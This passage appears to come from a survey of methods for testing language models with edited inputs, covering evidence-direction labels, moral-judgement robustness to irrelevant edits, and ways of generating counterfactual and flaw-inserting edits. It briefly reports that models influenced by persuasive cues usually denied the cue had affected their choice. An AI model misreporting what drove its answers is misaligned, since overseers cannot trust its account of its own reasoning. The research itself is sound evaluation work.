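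The researchers measured how often a model is either right on both of two such paraphrases or wrong on both. If θ is the share of one problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, this consistency is the average over all problems of

θ² + (1 − θ)²

A model that gets 80% of the paraphrases of each problem right has a consistency of 0.68. A model that gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. No tested model combined high accuracy with high consistency, so a single correct judgement of direction may depend partly on the phrasing.

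A single label can also hide opposite effects on different parts of a hypothesis. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split hypotheses into their smallest claims. In one example, a man stands beside a sculpture with a mallet and chisel, and the hypothesis is that he is trying to finish his sculpture for a church. The update is that he has just taken his first strike against the granite. Its overall label is "weakener", but it lowers the likelihood that he is finishing, somewhat raises the likelihood that he is working on a sculpture, and doesn't affect whether the sculpture is for a church.

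Many policy conclusions have several parts. If the proposal were to close Mill Street all year, evidence that takings rose only in summer would support closing it in summer but count against closing it all year. The editor can avoid a misleading label by predicting a direction for each part separately.

### When a model sees the direction but keeps its conclusion

A correct direction judgement doesn't guarantee that a model will revise its conclusion when it should. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested this by revealing facts one at a time. A program generates general rules with exceptions, using invented words so that models can't rely on what they know about, say, birds and penguins. After each new fact, the model says whether the hypothesis now holds (yes, no or unknown). In part of the test, it also says whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had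 no effect. The program works out the correct answers to both questions from the rules.

The most revealing cases are those where a model had accepted the hypothesis and a new fact then defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly called the fact weakening in 95.4% of these cases, but gave the right new answer about the hypothesis in only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Still accepting the hypothesis is a mistake here, because under the rules it no longer holds. In an informal argument, it would be fine to say "that weakens the case, but I still accept it".

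The researchers normally asked about the hypothesis before the direction. When they reversed the order, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B labelled as weakening fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. A tester who uses both questions should therefore keep the order fixed or try both orders.

Reasoning before answering may help. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning, it was right 67 percentage points more often after a supporting fact than after a defeating one. With reasoning, the difference was about one point. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its difference was still 67 points.

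### Choosing between a rule and a direction

An explicit rule lets a tester check the exact answer, including whether a model crosses a threshold at the right place. The tester can also use it to identify edits that should change nothing, like Wu and colleagues' control edits. But somebody has to write the rule, and if people disagree about how much sales should count, that person has to choose an answer without resolving the disagreement.

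A direction label can be applied to an argument as people make it, and people who weigh sales differently can still agree on the label. But it sets no threshold. If a model's rating of the case for closing Mill Street drops from 70 to 69 out of 100 when sales fall, the change is in the right direction but is only weak evidence that the model relied on the sales figures. A direction label also can't show that a model is wrong if it still recommends closure.

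Skill at tests with explicit rules carries over only partly to tests with direction labels. Training the small model Qwen3.5-4B on *ArgGYM* raised its success on new tasks of that type from 20.4% to 53.3%. Its accuracy on Rudinger and colleagues' direction labels rose only from 82.4% to 84.4%, partly because it gave a readable answer more often. The direction labels left less room for improvement, but the result is still a reason not to treat a good score with explicit rules as evidence that a model handles informal arguments well.

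For Mill Street, an editor could use both methods. The main test would leave the argument without a rule, change "rose" to "fell" and predict a lower rating for closure. A second test would add the 5% rule and compare rises of 6% and 3%. If a model fails the second test, it may have trouble using the sales figure even with an explicit rule. If it passes the second test but its rating doesn't change in the main test, it can use the figure but may give it little weight without a rule.

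## Edits that should leave a moral judgement unchanged

An editor can predict that some edits should not change the verdict. Suppose the council vote in the Mill Street argument is on a Monday, and the editor changes it to a Tuesday. People may disagree about closing the street, but hardly anyone thinks the answer depends on the day of the vote. If a model recommends the closure in the Monday version and opposes it in the Tuesday version, the model has made a mistake, even though nobody has settled which answer is right.

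Software testers use the same idea, which they call metamorphic testing, to check a relation between two outputs without verifying either one. For example, it is hard to check by hand that a navigation program has found the shortest route from A to B. But if every street is two-way, the shortest route from B to A must have the same length, so a program that gives two different lengths has made at least one mistake.

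For moral judgements, let V(x) be a model's verdict on a case x, and let t be an edit that changes nothing morally relevant. The test checks whether

V(t(x)) = V(x)

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, compare a model whose moral verdict changes after an irrelevant edit to one that gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is inexact because one of the two sums must be wrong, whereas both verdicts may be defensible in an evenly balanced dilemma. The changed verdict still shows that the model's answer depended on something irrelevant to the moral question, once the tester has allowed for verdicts that change by chance.

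### Rewording everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model edited each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, two changed the point of view, and six added persuasive cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

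The researchers also left 100 of the posts unedited and changed only the format of the question.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which a model reads before the user's message | 22.5% |
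| Giving no instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the range of chance. But the 8.3% is the share of posts on which any of three runs disagreed, while the models judged each edited post only once. One extra run of the original post would differ from the majority verdict less than 8.3% of the time, so the surface edits probably had a small effect beyond chance.

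Asking for the explanation first changed about as many verdicts as rewriting the post from another point of view. The 55% is harder to interpret because, without instructions, the models often offered advice and blamed nobody, and another model had to sort their replies into the five categories. When two people sorted a sample of the replies, they agreed on only 66% of them.

The changes were concentrated in unclear cases. Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed after 8.9% of the edits, compared with 50.6% for verdicts that blamed everyone.

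Persuasive cues did not always work as intended. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. The post ended by asking whether this was wrong, and the editing model replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models then switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. A human reader might do the same, since a narrator with no doubts can seem less considerate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that persuasive cues can add evidence, so the changed verdicts are not clearly faults.

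### Opposite cues, emotional stories and the order of reasons

An editor who pushes a model in only one direction can miss a bias that appears when the push is reversed. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) therefore used cues in pairs. In one task, models chose which of two groups of people to save from death. The researchers added a sentence saying, for instance, that people in a survey preferred to save the young, then replaced "young" with "old".

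On average, a cue shifted the choice rate in this task by 15.0 percentage points (17.7 on questions about social stereotypes and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas). Repeating the question without a cue shifted it by at most 2.5 points. In one extreme case, DeepSeek's rate went from 47% without a cue to either 2% or 95% after the addition of a sentence about which group a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favour, depending on the group named.

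In the first two tasks, models that looked impartial without a cue were easier to push one way than the other in about 40% of conditions. Some cues backfired. When DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old people, it normally saved the old. It saved the young in five of eight attempts when the cue favoured the young, and in six of eight when the cue favoured the old. Testing only the cue that favoured the young would have made it look as if persuasion had worked. Models rarely recognised a backfire. In a sample of backfires, they identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice 78% of the time.

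One kind of cue was a set of three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved, which a model could reasonably treat as instructions. But the shifts were about as large when Blandfort and colleagues counted only cues that were single sentences in the user's message.

Irrelevant material that favours neither side can also influence a model. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic and another about a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories generally made models more likely to break moral rules and more disapproving of other people. The effect was largest on the small model Llama-3.2-3B. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered its average probability of following the rule by more than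 30%.

Most of that drop seems to come from adding a story, whatever its tone. Pleasant and neutral stories also made this model less likely to follow the rules, and across all the models the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most a little over 10%. GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift on two of the three question sets. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, but letting them reason before answering reduced the effect in clear-cut cases.

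Irrelevant additions, such as small talk about the weather, made no difference to the final advice of the models that Tennant and colleagues tested in June 2026. The researchers simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, using 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning. In each conversation, a simulated user gave one reason for an action and one against it, then asked what to do.

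Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of together reversed it in 10% to 24%. On average, the models favoured the last reason only when the reasons came in separate messages. Chance may explain some of the reversals, but it would not produce this preference. The user's own opinion had a smaller effect. It moved the Gemini and GPT models' ratings towards the user's view by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale, and had no significant effect on Claude's.

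### Swapping action and inaction

In some tests, a consistent model has to change its answer between versions. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit a deer and badly injured it. In one version, a friend will euthanise the deer only if the driver asks, and the question is whether to ask. In the other, the friend is about to euthanise it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

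| Answers (ask the friend / stop the friend) | What happens to the deer | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / no | It dies quickly in both versions | Prefers euthanasia |
| No / yes | It goes on suffering in both | Prefers no euthanasia |
| No / no | It suffers in the first and dies in the second | Prefers inaction (omission bias) |
| Yes / yes | It dies in the first and suffers in the second | Prefers action (action bias) |

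A consistent model should give opposite answers to the two questions in each pair. Eight models answered 218 such pairs. Llama-3.1-70B was the most consistent, with opposite answers to 84.4% of them. The share of pairs answered "no" twice ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B, but Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" twice most often, for 22.7% of pairs.

These rates would be lower for a more typical set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each dilemma from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only those on which the perspectives supported opposite outcomes. Double "no" answers averaged about 30% on these dilemmas, but about 17% on a random sample of all 657 usable ones. When the researchers told models to state the relevant moral principle before answering, double "no" answers became less common on average, but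 double "yes" answers became more common.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

A model can give the same verdict on both versions of a case and still miss something important. Two studies with the same lead author examined which features of a case models detect and reached different conclusions.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had lay people, philosophers and six models list the morally relevant features of short stories. Raters then saw pairs of answers and picked the better one. On 12 published stories, four of the models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and none did worse. On 12 new stories that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words, three of the six did worse than the lay people. The philosophers did no better than the lay people.

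The differences were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its estimated score implies that raters would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 41% of the time. The comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain why the models did worse on the new stories. The irrelevant details may explain it, but those stories were also unpublished, so the models may have done worse because they could not have memorised them. The study cannot separate the two effects.

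In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models each case with and without irrelevant material. The additions included Shaw and colleagues' emotional stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories.

| | 2025 study | July 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 published and 12 new stories | 1,000 generated cases, with and without irrelevant material |
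| Standard of comparison | A lay person's answer | The same model's answer to the clean case |
| Method of comparison | People choose the better answer | A program measures similarity in meaning |
| Result with irrelevant material | Three of six models did worse than lay people | All eight models named similar features |

The program turns each feature a model names into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for features with similar meanings. It then matches each feature to the closest one in the model's other list and averages the similarity scores, which can be at most 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for a model's answers to two unrelated cases. A very small model often scored near or below the range for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect some failures.

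It could still miss an important one. Suppose a model names five features in the clean case. With irrelevant details added, it names four of them again, each with a similarity of 0.9, but drops the fifth, whose closest match scores only 0.6. The average is

(4 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.84

which is within the range that the study counts as stable, even if the dropped feature was the one that should decide the case. The number of features that models named did change significantly in most conditions. The researchers think this was mostly a change of format, but accept that their measure may be too coarse to tell. They also point out that a model could pass by giving the same generic list for every case.

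The studies are therefore compatible. The first suggests that some models from 2024 and 2025 identified less of what mattered than a careful lay person when the case did not point it out. The second suggests that newer models name much the same features when irrelevant material is added, but it does not show that those features are the right ones.

### Who decides that a detail is irrelevant

These tests don't require knowing the correct verdict, but somebody still has to decide which details are morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement. Shaw and colleagues call the notion "highly subjective and contextual". They left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse somebody from their usual duties.

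The omission test depends on a more disputed judgement, because many philosophers think doing harm differs morally from allowing it, as the argument over Rachels's bathtub cases showed. Someone who believes they have no right to decide whether the deer lives could answer "no" both times on principle. Even the order of reasons might matter in conversation, since people sometimes save their main concern for last.

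Point-of-view edits are a good test of the objection because van Nuenen and Sachdeva classed them as leaving the conflict unchanged, and these edits had the largest effect of any made to the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 posts with edits of all kinds and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But the published examples show that the point-of-view edits also changed other things.

One of the two edits kept the posts in the first person but removed the forum's language, so "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?" These are different questions, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but may not be an asshole. This edit changed 21.3% of verdicts.

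The other edit turned the narrator into "the main person" and changed 27.3%. In one example, the narrator's ex had given them a gaming chair and told them to keep it after they broke up. In the edited version, the ex is a "partner" and the break-up is missing, which could matter a great deal in a dispute over the chair.

Even a more careful edit would change how far readers can trust the account. A first-person post gives one side of a quarrel, while the same events in the third person read like a neutral report, which a reader might reasonably be more willing to believe. If this were the main cause of the changed verdicts, we would expect the models to side with the narrator more often in the third-person versions. But across the two edits together, they blamed either party alone less often, and blamed everyone or no one more often.

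The instructions to the models may also have changed along with the story, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe them in one place as tailored to each format and in another as identical. Tailored instructions could explain some of the effect, because changing only the format of the question altered more than a fifth of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that point-of-view edits can change how responsible a person seems, or how close two people are. The 24.3% therefore shows that presentation strongly affects these models, but it does not measure how often they make mistakes.

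Surface edits are less likely to change a verdict, but some still do. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. In another post, a sentence about unusually warm weather had the same effect, which is much harder to justify.

The objection is weaker for details like the weather, because people who disagree about a verdict can often agree about which details are irrelevant to it. A shopkeeper and a cyclist can both accept that the day of the vote doesn't matter, even if they never agree about Mill Street. But if Monday is market day and the shopkeepers can't attend, the day might affect whether the vote is fair. An editor should therefore ask people on both sides whether a detail matters in this particular argument. If they disagree, the editor can still use the edit to learn what affects a model,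 but a changed verdict is not evidence of a fault.

### Why a test also needs edits that matter

A model that always answers "keep the street open" passes every test in which the verdict should stay the same, including the Monday and Tuesday test. But it would also give the same answer if an edit introduced a fall in takings, a hospital bus or a fire.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) address this in a *Nature* paper on how to test the moral competence of language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they distinguish giving acceptable answers (moral performance) from giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable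 commitments.

One recommendation for testing models' moral judgements is to write questions with many replaceable details, some relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, so a model's verdict should change when the party is added but not when the day of the lie changes from Monday to Tuesday. Other recommendations are to vary the wording and format of each question, and to use new questions that models cannot have memorised.

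Tennant and colleagues included relevant edits as a control. They had one model write a new fact that counted against another model's advice. For example, if the model had told a hotel guest to expose unethical practices at a resort, the guest might reply that they had no wifi and were leaving in two hours. On everyday dilemmas, all four models changed their advice in the expected direction, by as much as 0.66 on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On dilemmas that an AI agent might face, Claude's advice changed by only 0.15 on average when the new fact favoured the action. Claude's resistance to users' opinions may therefore come partly from a general tendency to keep its advice the same, at least in those dilemmas.

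People can dispute which edits are morally relevant, just as they can dispute which are irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, edited dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. Some edits spelled out the benefits, some described the victim's suffering vividly, and some replaced a stranger with a family member. Across 22 models, most of the resulting shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer treat all three kinds of edit as morally relevant, but someone who thinks every life matters equally might deny that family ties are.

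People's answers can show how an edit usually affects moral judgements, but not whether it should. In a survey of 132 people, replacing a stranger with a family member had the largest effect, 12.2 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, 8.3 points. For most of the models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the edits as people did, so a tester cannot use a model's verdict on the unedited case to infer how it will react to a relevant change.

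## Writing the edit

Changing "rose" to "fell" in the Mill Street argument means editing one word. In a forty-page report to the council, the same sales figure might appear in the summary, a table, a caption and several later paragraphs, and the rewriter would have to change it in all of them. The rewriter can be a person, a program built for such edits, or a language model that follows a prompt. These options differ in cost and requirements. Many of the programs work only where a classifier can label every version of the text, which rules them out for most informal arguments.

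### People

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, the small edits to test items that usually change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues advise writers to start by listing the abilities the dataset should test. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing, because the edits would then reflect that one model's weaknesses.

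They did this for ten datasets. One of them, PERSPECTRUM, contains debate claims and statements that support or oppose each claim. In one item, the claim is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and the opposing statement is that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they should remove. After a writer changed the claim to one in favour of banning uniforms, the same statement supported it.

Each PERSPECTRUM item took about three minutes, one for the writer to negate the claim and one for each of the two people who settled the new label. The work probably went quickly because the label records only whether a perspective supports or opposes the claim, so nobody had to decide, for example, whether schools should require uniforms. The writers also reworded claims instead of just inserting "not". They changed "Should we live in space?" to "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?", which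 sounds natural but isn't a strict opposite, because someone could want to keep the ambition and still think nobody should act on it.

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labelled 90.3% of the original PERSPECTRUM items correctly and 85.7% of the edited ones. It got both versions right in 78.8% of pairs. People scored 91.5% and 90.3%, so the edited items were not much harder to understand. On a dataset of questions that require arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on the edited questions. These scores are old, but scoring the pair together is still useful, because a model that relies on the tone of the statement about uniforms instead of its claim gets one version right and the other wrong, and only the joint score counts that as a failure.

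In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to edit film reviews. Each worker had to reverse a review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, and another put the words "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. They combined the rest with the originals to make training data, which they called counterfactually augmented data.

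Two workers edited each review, and only about a quarter of the places that either changed were changed by both. This overlap was 41.6% in the shortest reviews and 16.2% in the longest. If a film review has several minimal edits that reverse its verdict, a policy argument will have at least as many. An editor should therefore tell the writer which premise to change and how, rather than ask only for a different conclusion.

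The edited reviews showed that classifiers of the time relied on words incidental to the verdict. After training on 1,700 original reviews, a simple classifier that weighs individual words scored 80% on original reviews but 51% on edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Workers had no reason to change those words, so the words appeared with both verdicts in the combined data. After training on both kinds of review, the classifier scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited ones. Training it on twice as many original reviews instead gave only 54.3% on edited ones.

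Edits by experts may be harder for a model to classify than edits by paid workers. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 19,000 original reviews, its accuracy fell from 93.2% on originals to 88.3% on the workers' edits. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same test reviews, and BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. People scored about 94% on both the originals and the experts' edits, so the experts had not simply written unclear reviews. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that matter, which could explain the difference.

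Edited text can also be recognisable. BERT told original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model under test might react to traces of the editing instead of the target change, which is a good reason to have the same rewriter produce both the target edits and the neutral ones.

The workers' instructions need some changes to suit an argument. Nobody has settled the verdict on the Mill Street argument, so an editor can't ask for a version that fits a given verdict. The editor can instead specify the target change, "takings fell by about 8%", and ask a second person whether the text now reports a fall.

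The other two instructions conflict. Falling takings fit best with the conclusion that the street should stay open to cars, so a conscientious writer might change the conclusion as well. The editor can avoid this, and keep "takings fell" from reading like a misprint, by removing "because" from both versions, listing the premises as facts, and ending with the question of whether the city should close the street.

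### Programs that search for a different label

Wang and colleagues sort the ways of producing edits into four groups:

- people write them;
- a model learns to produce the whole edit at once;
- a program picks the words to change and then replaces them;
- a language model follows a prompt.

Methods that learn the whole edit at once usually minimise a sum such as

L = dist(x, c) + λ × ℓ(f(c), y′)

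As before, x is the original text, c is the edited text, f is the classifier and y′ is the target label. The first term grows as c differs more from x, and the second, weighted by λ, grows as the classifier's output gets further from y′. Wang and colleagues note that these methods give the user little control over which words change.

Programs that choose the words first are easier to follow. A well-known one is MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built to explain a classifier's decisions. It uses a second model, the editor, whose job is to fill gaps in a text. In training, the editor sees texts with important words blanked out, together with a label, and learns to restore the words. It thereby learns which words tend to go with which label. MiCE then edits a new text as follows:

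1. It takes the classifier's second most likely label as the target. For a positive film review, the target is "negative".
2. It measures how strongly each word affects the classifier's output, using gradients (the rate at which the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly).
3. It blanks out a share of the words, starting with those that have the strongest effect.
4. The editor fills the gaps 15 times, with the target label as a guide.
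5. The classifier scores each draft. If none receives the target label, MiCE blanks out more words, and if one does, it tries fewer. It tests four shares between 0% and 55%.
6. It keeps the three best drafts and edits them again, for up to three rounds, until it has a draft with the target label.

MiCE changed the label of every film review in the test, changing about 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded in 91.5% of cases and changed about 33% of the words. Even the smallest edit MiCE finds may contain unnecessary changes, because it doesn't check whether part of the edit would have been enough.

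MiCE's edits show what the classifier relies on, which can differ from what the text means. In one favourable review, MiCE changed the rating from 7/10 to 4/10. The classifier then labelled the review negative, although the text was still overwhelmingly positive. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 reviews. MiCE's edits were only slightly larger, but on average it changed only 30% of the words that the people had changed. This makes MiCE a poor substitute for a human editor when the goal is to change a premise's meaning, though it isn't a fault in a tool for explaining classifiers.

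MiCE uses the classifier to choose a target, find the important words and decide when to stop. Nobody has a classifier that gives the correct conclusion of the Mill Street argument. An editor could train one to recognise whether a text favours closing a street, but its prediction would probably depend most on the words "should close", so MiCE would change the conclusion and leave the sales figures unchanged.

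The editor could also use the language model under test as the classifier, if its gradients were available. But the search would stop only when the model's advice changed, so that change could not also count as the test's result.

Polyjuice, a program from 2021, edits sentences without needing a target label. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), its makers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on existing collections of edited sentences. A user gives it a sentence and, optionally, a code for the kind of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes, including negation, quantifier, insert and delete. For premise (1), the negation code might give "takings did not rise", and the quantifier code might change "two nearby cities" to "several nearby cities".

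This suits informal arguments better, because the editor chooses the kind of change and decides separately what should follow from it. But *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that Polyjuice had to learn from examples of finished edits, which many tasks don't have. Polyjuice's makers recommend about 10,000 examples for each code. A language model that follows instructions can now attempt the same edits without special training.

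### Prompted language models

A prompt can describe the target change in ordinary words, without a classifier or a collection of examples, but it gives the editor less control. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that language models did not always change the right elements or change them by the right amount, even with clear instructions. Quality also fell quickly as texts got longer, and some edits cut the text short or summarised it. Newer models handle long texts better, but if a model tidies up a paragraph while changing one figure in it, the tidying is still an off-target change.

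The rewriter also has to understand the text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, used edits by GPT-3.5 as extra training data for small models. GPT-3.5 was about 93% accurate at judging sentiment, and its edits raised the small models' accuracy on that task by about 11 percentage points. On a hard test of identifying how two things in a sentence are related, GPT-3.5 scored only 22%, and its edits lowered the small models' scores by about 4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's skill at a task limits the quality of its edits. GPT-4's irrelevant switch from crosswords to sports in CLOMO fits this pattern.

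The most relevant system for arguments comes from Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They had language models damage the reasoning in published AI conference papers to test whether programs that write peer reviews detect when a paper's conclusions no longer follow from its results.

Their map of a paper has four levels. Methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support findings, which are the paper's claimed contributions. They assume that every item supporting a conclusion or finding is necessary, so breaking one link is enough to damage the finding. Many policy arguments don't meet this condition because they also contain independent reasons.

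The system uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in several stages:

1. **Map the paper.** The model summarises the paper's goal, lists its empirical findings and ranks them by importance. It then finds the conclusions behind each finding and the results behind each conclusion, and records the passages where they appear.
2. **Break a link on the map.** The model changes one item connected to the most important finding, so that the support for it fails.
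3. **Carry the change through the text.** It edits the passages that mention the changed item, including tables and captions. It leaves the figures themselves alone.
4. **Check the edit.** A language model judges whether the edit is relevant, minimal and plausible. If the edit fails, the system tries the next finding.

There are three kinds of damaging edit. The first overstates a finding, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition. The second adds something to the conclusion that the experiments never showed. In one paper, a method had improved accuracy by 5%, and the model added "an even greater improvement of 7%" elsewhere. The third weakens or reverses a result but leaves the conclusion unchanged. In another paper, the edit lowered ChatGPT's consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

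Carrying the change through the text is the hardest part, because the rewriter has to know where to stop. Suppose the rewriter changes the sales figure in the council's forty-page report. If the summary still mentions a rise, the report contradicts itself, and a reader may notice the contradiction without thinking about whether the argument holds. If the rewriter also changes the recommendation, the argument is sound again and there is no flaw to detect. The rewriter should update every mention of the sales figure but not the recommendation it supports.

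Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of 139 items the system had extracted and judged 77% of them accurate. In 12% of the sample, the model had pointed to the wrong passage, so Dycke and Gurevych changed the prompts to require exact quotations. The 77% figure predates this change.

The same people then checked 92 damaged papers made from 10 originals. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal.

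The 90.2% is less certain than it looks because the raters often disagreed about damage. They were trained and had each paper's argument mapped out, but on the 25 damaged papers that several of them rated, their agreement about damage was only 0.20 on a scale similar to kappa. If they were choosing between yes and no, two raters gave the same answer only about 60% of the time. They could often see what had changed without agreeing on whether it mattered. Some disagreements concerned small additions such as the word "significant", which can be a statistical claim or just emphasis. The raters agreed more on whether an edit was minimal (0.57).

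### What the damaged papers showed

Dycke and Gurevych made 391 damaged versions and 540 neutral ones from 133 papers. The neutral edits switched between active and passive sentences or between American and British spelling, added small language errors, or altered the layout. They then compared each review of an edited paper with a review of the original on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score.

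The reviewers included five general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4), given either a plain prompt or one containing a conference's guidelines. The others were TreeReviewer, which splits the review among several copies of a model, and two systems trained on peer reviews, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer. None reacted significantly more to damaging edits than to neutral ones on any of the three measures.

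To compare the reviewers, the researchers calculated for each measure

z = |D − N| / σ

where D is the average change in the review after damaging edits, N is the average change after neutral edits, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits. Averaged over the three measures, Reviewer2 had the highest z, at 0.126. As a check, the researchers also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. Its z was 1.702, and the statistical test detected its reaction easily.

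This check shows that the method can detect a reviewer that always responds, but not that it would detect one that notices a flaw in one paper out of five. The reviews also varied a great deal even when the edit was neutral. Depending on the reviewer, only 27% to 57% of all the points in the reviews of an original and its neutral version appeared in both. With so much variation, a single relevant remark could easily be missed.

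A newer study, *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), used Dycke and Gurevych's collection to measure how often reviews identify the inserted errors. It tested a reviewing system that keeps a log of claims and open questions as it reads. The system's final reviews identified 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems. These figures don't contradict the earlier result, which measured average changes in tone or score. They do suggest that finding no significant effect on those averages doesn't mean that reviewing systems miss every error.

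Whether a model finds a flaw also depends on what it is asked. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an experiment with 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a review but did better when asked to look for errors. A model that gives general advice about Mill Street might likewise fail to mention a bad inference that it would find if asked to look for one.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first picked sentences at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the surrounding paragraph to create a contradiction. Some edits affected a claim in the abstract, others a trivial detail of the experiment. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro map the links between statements in each paper, and chose one statement at each distance from the main claim, counted in links. This gave 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers. Reviewers found fewer of the contradictions further from the main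 claim, which supports using distance as a rough guide to importance.

These edits replace a passage with one that contradicts the paper, so a reviewer can find them by comparing passages. Dycke and Gurevych's reviewers, by contrast, had to notice that a conclusion no longer had enough support. In an audit of 50 of the contradictions, people judged that 34% fit poorly with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A poor fit can reveal an edit, so reviewers may find some edits through the writing rather than the logic.

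A tester also needs to know how often a reviewer objects to a sound paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 papers and gave twelve reviewing systems both the edited and unedited copies. Without the unedited copies, a reviewer that objects to everything would appear to be good at finding errors.

### What each kind of rewriter costs

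The studies edited texts of very different lengths, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| Rewriter | Text | Time per edit | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (Gardner and colleagues) | Mostly short test items | 1–3 minutes for most datasets, 10–15 for sentence grammar | Listing the abilities to test |
| Paid workers (Kaushik and colleagues) | Film reviews | About 5 minutes, for $0.65 | Reading every edit to reject bad ones |
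| MiCE (Ross and colleagues) | Film reviews | About 15 seconds | Training the model that fills the gaps |
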